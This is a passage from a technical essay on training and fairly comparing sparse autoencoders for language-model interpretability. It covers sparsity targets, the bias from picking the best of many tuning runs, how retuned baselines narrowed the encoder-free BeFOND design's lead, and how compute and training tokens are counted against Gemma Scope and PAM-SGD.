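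A team can also change the sparsity after training. Gao and colleagues replaced the activation function of finished ReLU SAEs with TopK or a fixed threshold, which makes them sparser without another training run. They found that training with a weak L1 penalty and then replacing the activation function was sometimes more efficient than training with a stronger penalty. A TopK SAE trained at one value of k also works at lower values, but its reconstructions get substantially worse when k rises much above its training value. Adding a second loss term computed at 4k fixed this but made reconstruction at k slightly worse.

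The most direct answer to the argument for TopK is to train a penalty-based SAE toward a target L0, as Gemma Scope 2 does. On synthetic data, Vafaii and colleagues trained three JumpReLU SAEs with a target of 45 and got L0 values between 44.8 and 45.1. Three ReLU SAEs also came within half a percent of their target of 35. A later JumpReLU recipe adapts the penalty strength during training and reached 39.96 for a target of 40. With a method like this, neither design needs extra runs to reach the chosen L0, though the penalty-based one still needs a starting coefficient.

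None of these methods removes the need to decide which L0 is best. On Gemma 2 2B, the same team trained BatchTopK SAEs at two target L0 values for each width, chosen in a pilot study. The better target for single-latent probing was 400 at 16,384 latents and 800 at 524,288. At 65,536 latents, 400 was better for probing but 800 was better for RAVEL, which tests whether one can change a single fact the model represents about an entity without disturbing others. A team that doesn't know the best L0 in advance therefore has to train at several values with TopK as well.

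### The best of n trials

A team that tries more settings can expect a better final score, partly because it finds better settings and partly because it has more chances to be lucky. If F(v) is the probability that one trial scores v or less, the best of n independent trials scores v or less only when all n do, which has probability F(v)ⁿ. For possible scores v₁ < v₂ < … < v_m, the expected best is

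$$E[\text{best of } n] = \sum_{i=1}^{m} v_i\left[F(v_i)^n - F(v_{i-1})^n\right],$$

with F(v₀) = 0. A team can apply this to its own records by letting F(v) be the share of its trials that scored v or less. If four trials scored 0.70, 0.72, 0.74 and 0.80, the expected score is 0.74 for one trial, 0.76 for the best of two and 0.78 for the best of four. Reporting only 0.80 would hide how many attempts a reader should expect to need.

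When scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best of 2 trials is 0.56 standard deviations above the average. It is 1.16 above for 5 trials, 1.87 for 20 and 2.16 for 40. In the earlier example with 2 tuning runs for A and 20 for B, B would finish 1.3 standard deviations ahead on average even if the two architectures were equally good.

How much this matters depends on the score. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin evaluated the same Gemma Scope SAE five times with different random seeds, so all the variation came from the evaluation. The table adds an estimate of how far the best of 20 such evaluations would exceed the average, assuming a normal distribution. The last column is the smallest difference between two single evaluations that Chanin would treat as reliable.

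| Score | Average | Standard deviation | Gain from best of 20 | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.017 | 0.035 |
| Automated descriptions of latents | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.039 | 0.083 |

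The last score measures whether removing certain latents damages one classifier but not others. Luck alone could raise it by about 40%, but would barely change the first score. Differences between training runs add to this noise, so the gain from picking the best of 20 separately trained SAEs would be larger.

A team can easily remove the effect of luck from its score by rerunning its winning settings with new seeds, which preserves any real improvement from tuning. Vafaii and colleagues did much of this for their baselines on Gemma 2 2B, choosing the candidate values of L0 with one seed and reporting averages over five others. Rerunning doesn't correct for the real improvements that the less-tuned design missed by being tuned less.

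Comparing two architectures under identical settings is fair only if those settings suit both equally well. He et al. compared TopK with ReLU SAEs on Llama-3.1-8B "holding all other hyperparameters constant" and found that TopK reduced L0 from about 150 to 50 while reconstructing as well or better. However, a learning rate that works well for TopK might be too high for ReLU. The learning rate probably doesn't explain all of the threefold difference in L0, and OpenAI also found TopK ahead of ReLU after a separate sweep for each. But a comparison under identical settings can't establish how large TopK's advantage is.

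### A ranking that changed with tuning

The paper on BeFOND, the encoder-free design described earlier, gives the clearest evidence of how much tuning matters. Vafaii and colleagues tested it on synthetic activations built from 16,384 known features, so they could score how closely each SAE's directions matched the true ones, with 1 being a perfect match. They trained three established designs twice, first with ordinary recipes and then with recipes from a published sweep. The new recipes changed the target L0, lowered the learning rate toward the end of training, and either revived dead latents or kept latents from dying. Both versions trained on about 200 million examples.

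| Design | Match, original recipe | Match, retuned | Dead latents, original | Dead latents, retuned | Share of gap to BeFOND closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 0.54 | 0.81 | 1,672 | 504 | 76% |
| JumpReLU | 0.48 | 0.86 | 8,092 | 367 | 91% |
| Matryoshka | 0.58 | 0.84 | 5,159 | 495 | 82% |

BeFOND scored 0.90 and beat every baseline in both comparisons, but retuning the baselines removed most of its lead. It kept more of its lead on rare features. On a 0-to-1 score for detecting the least frequent quarter of features, BeFOND got 0.95 and the best retuned baseline, Matryoshka, got 0.85.

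Retuning also changed the ranking of the three established designs. JumpReLU was last with the original recipes, when almost half of its latents were dead, and first after retuning, with the same architecture, data and number of training examples. The retuned results come from a single seed, so another seed might put Matryoshka slightly ahead of JumpReLU. But another seed is very unlikely to erase JumpReLU's improvement, since its original scores differed by only 0.002 across three seeds.

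The paper's main figure compares the architectures using their original recipes and shows BeFOND leading JumpReLU by 0.42. The lead shrinks to 0.04 in the appendix, which compares them using retuned recipes.

### BeFOND and the 50 million tokens

Vafaii and colleagues also compared BeFOND with Gemma Scope's SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. They trained BeFOND's decoder on 50 million tokens, whereas Google DeepMind used 8 billion for most widths and 4 billion for the narrowest. At 524,288 latents, BeFOND scored higher on single-latent probing and RAVEL with 1/160 as many training tokens.

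BeFOND first whitened the activations, using a transformation computed from 500 million tokens to make their coordinates uncorrelated and give them equal variance. If those tokens include the 50 million already counted, BeFOND needed activations for 500 million different tokens, and the ratio falls from 160 to 16, or from 80 to 8 against the narrowest Gemma Scope SAEs. If the two sets are separate, the first ratio falls to 14.5.

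The same correction reduces the earlier figure of a 1,300-fold saving in training tokens to about 16-fold, because BeFOND was already using whitening statistics computed from 500 million tokens when it matched Gemma Scope's probing score.

Counting the whitening data makes much less difference to compute. Running the first half of Gemma 2 2B over 500 million tokens takes roughly 10¹⁸ FLOP. A Gemma Scope SAE with 524,288 latents took an estimated 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP to train, over 100 times as much. Other SAEs on the same layer can also reuse the whitening statistics. The 16-fold figure is therefore relevant when data is limited, rather than compute.

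The compute comparison mainly needs correcting because BeFOND is slower per token than BatchTopK. On eight H200 GPUs, about a million tokens took 989 seconds with BeFOND at this width and 70 seconds with BatchTopK. The table extrapolates from those timings.

| Run, 524,288 latents | Tokens | Estimated H200-hours |
|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 8 |
| BeFOND | 50 million | 110 |
| BatchTopK, with Gemma Scope's token count | 8 billion | 1,250 |

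BeFOND would use about one-eleventh as many GPU-hours as a BatchTopK run of Gemma Scope's length. This is still a large reduction, but based on the first row, much of it seems to come from stopping early. The next table gives the scores.

| SAE, 524,288 latents | Training tokens | Single-latent probing | RAVEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 0.773 | 0.748 |
| Matryoshka | 50 million | 0.774 | 0.743 |
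| BeFOND | 50 million | 0.789 | 0.827 |
| Gemma Scope, best L0 | 8 billion | 0.774 | 0.756 |

On probing, ordinary designs trained on the same 50 million tokens did as well as Gemma Scope, except at 65,536 and 131,072 latents, where they were behind by just under 0.01. BatchTopK comes close to Gemma Scope with the same 160-fold reduction and takes a fourteenth of BeFOND's time, so a reader can't credit the whole reduction to BeFOND's architecture.

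The BatchTopK and Gemma Scope SAEs also differ in sparsity. The BatchTopK SAE had a target L0 of 800, while the best Gemma Scope SAE at this width had an L0 of 227. At every width in the team's evaluation, Gemma Scope's best probing score came from the SAE with the highest L0, so an even denser one might have scored better. Google DeepMind chose its sparsity levels to cover a useful range, not to maximize this score.

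BeFOND's own contribution is clearer from the comparison with BatchTopK at equal tokens, where BeFOND led by 0.016 on probing and 0.079 on RAVEL. Both leads are several times larger than the noise Chanin measured for these scores. With equal GPU time, BatchTopK could have trained on about 700 million tokens. It is doubtful that this would close the gap on RAVEL, since a Gemma Scope SAE of a different design still scored 0.756 after 8 billion tokens. A BatchTopK run of that length on whitened activations would be a better test.

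The BatchTopK and Matryoshka baselines on Gemma used the same constant learning rate at every width, while BeFOND's learning rate fell during training and several of its other settings changed with width. He et al. report that lowering the learning rate toward the end "significantly benefits SAE training", and the retuned baselines on synthetic data also did this. Better-tuned baselines might therefore remove some of BeFOND's lead on Gemma, as they did on synthetic data.

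BeFOND also seems to need more tuning, as new designs often do. In one synthetic-data study, the team used 72 short runs to test how two of BeFOND's settings affected sparsity and recovery. With 20 full-length tuning runs for BeFOND and 2 for BatchTopK, the break-even formula gives about 2,300 H200-hours for a single BeFOND SAE. BatchTopK would take about 3,700 H200-hours at 8 billion tokens per run, or 23 at 50 million. The baseline's training token count affects this comparison far more than the number of tuning runs does.

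### A faster way to fit the decoder

*SplInterp* (Budd, Ideami and colleagues, 2025) proposed PAM-SGD, a training method that also aims to reduce the data an SAE needs. The standard method trains the encoder and decoder together by gradient descent. PAM-SGD alternates between training the encoder by gradient descent and solving for the decoder exactly, which is possible because finding the best decoder for a fixed encoder is an ordinary least-squares problem.

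PAM-SGD and the standard training method were compared on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, using SAEs with 4,096 latents and the same amounts of data for both. With ReLU, PAM-SGD reached a lower test loss, especially when data was scarce, and about 15% better sparsity. With TopK, PAM-SGD became unstable unless k was large. Even at k = 320 and k = 640, it did worse than the standard method. The difference was slight with a little or a lot of data, but substantial with amounts in between.

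The advantage therefore depends on the architecture. Budd and colleagues tested both ReLU and TopK and reported the failure on TopK, which makes their result more useful to a team choosing a design. If they had tested only ReLU, they could have reported a general gain in data efficiency, and a team using TopK would have adopted a method that made its SAEs worse.

Methods trained on the same amount of data can use different amounts of compute, and the difference grows with width. The usual way to solve for the decoder is to sum the products of every pair of latents over the whole dataset. Without exploiting sparsity, this takes 2M² FLOP per token for a width of M, compared with 12dM for an ordinary training step. The ratio is M/(6d), which is about 0.3 for the SAEs in the experiment, so each exact solution would add fairly little. For an SAE with 131,072 latents on the same model, the ratio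 would be 9.5, and the matrix of products would take up 69 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. Exploiting sparsity would reduce the arithmetic, but the small experiment doesn't show that PAM-SGD would use less compute at the widths of the large releases.

### When tuning is paid for once

Tuning compute matters less when a team builds a suite. The team searches for settings once and uses them for hundreds of SAEs, so the search adds very little compute per SAE. In the first example, B needed ten times as many tuning runs as A but still used little more than half as much compute for 256 SAEs.

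Whether the reply holds depends on how many times a team has to repeat the search. If the team divides its SAEs into G groups and tunes each group separately, the total becomes (Gs + N)c, and B breaks even at 16 SAEs per group. The table shows this for a suite of 256 SAEs.

| Separate searches | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the whole suite | 258 | 138 |
| 16 | 288 | 288 |
| 128, one per position in the model | 512 | 1,408 |

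He et al. used a single learning rate for all 256 SAEs in Llama Scope. They rescaled the activations at every position to the same average length, much as Google DeepMind did for Gemma Scope. These suites show that one group of settings can be good enough for a whole model, at least when the activations are rescaled.

The settings may not have been the best at every position. The 32 wide attention SAEs with many inactive latents used the same learning rate as the others. The attention outputs themselves might have caused the inactivity, but a learning rate that didn't transfer would have the same effect. If the learning rate was the cause, the suite should have had at least two tuning searches.

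Settings transfer less well across widths. OpenAI's rule for the learning rate lets a team calculate a new value instead of searching for it, but BeFOND's settings changed less predictably. Vafaii and colleagues lowered the target length of its decoder directions from 4 at the narrowest width to 0.5 at the widest. At the widest, they also changed the strength of the sparsity term and the inference step size. Unless someone finds a rule for these changes, a team training BeFOND SAEs at a new width will probably have to redo some tuning.

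A published recipe lets other teams skip the search. The retuned JumpReLU baseline improved from 0.48 to 0.86 with settings that someone else had already released. For a team that can use such a recipe unchanged, s is close to zero and compute per run is the right basis for comparison. New architectures are at a disadvantage because their inventors have to do all the tuning themselves, while users of TopK and JumpReLU benefit from several years of other people's runs.

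Spreading tuning compute over many SAEs also doesn't correct a quality comparison for unequal tuning. If a new design gets 50 tuning runs and the baseline keeps its default settings, the comparison will overstate the new design's lead, however many SAEs are trained afterward.
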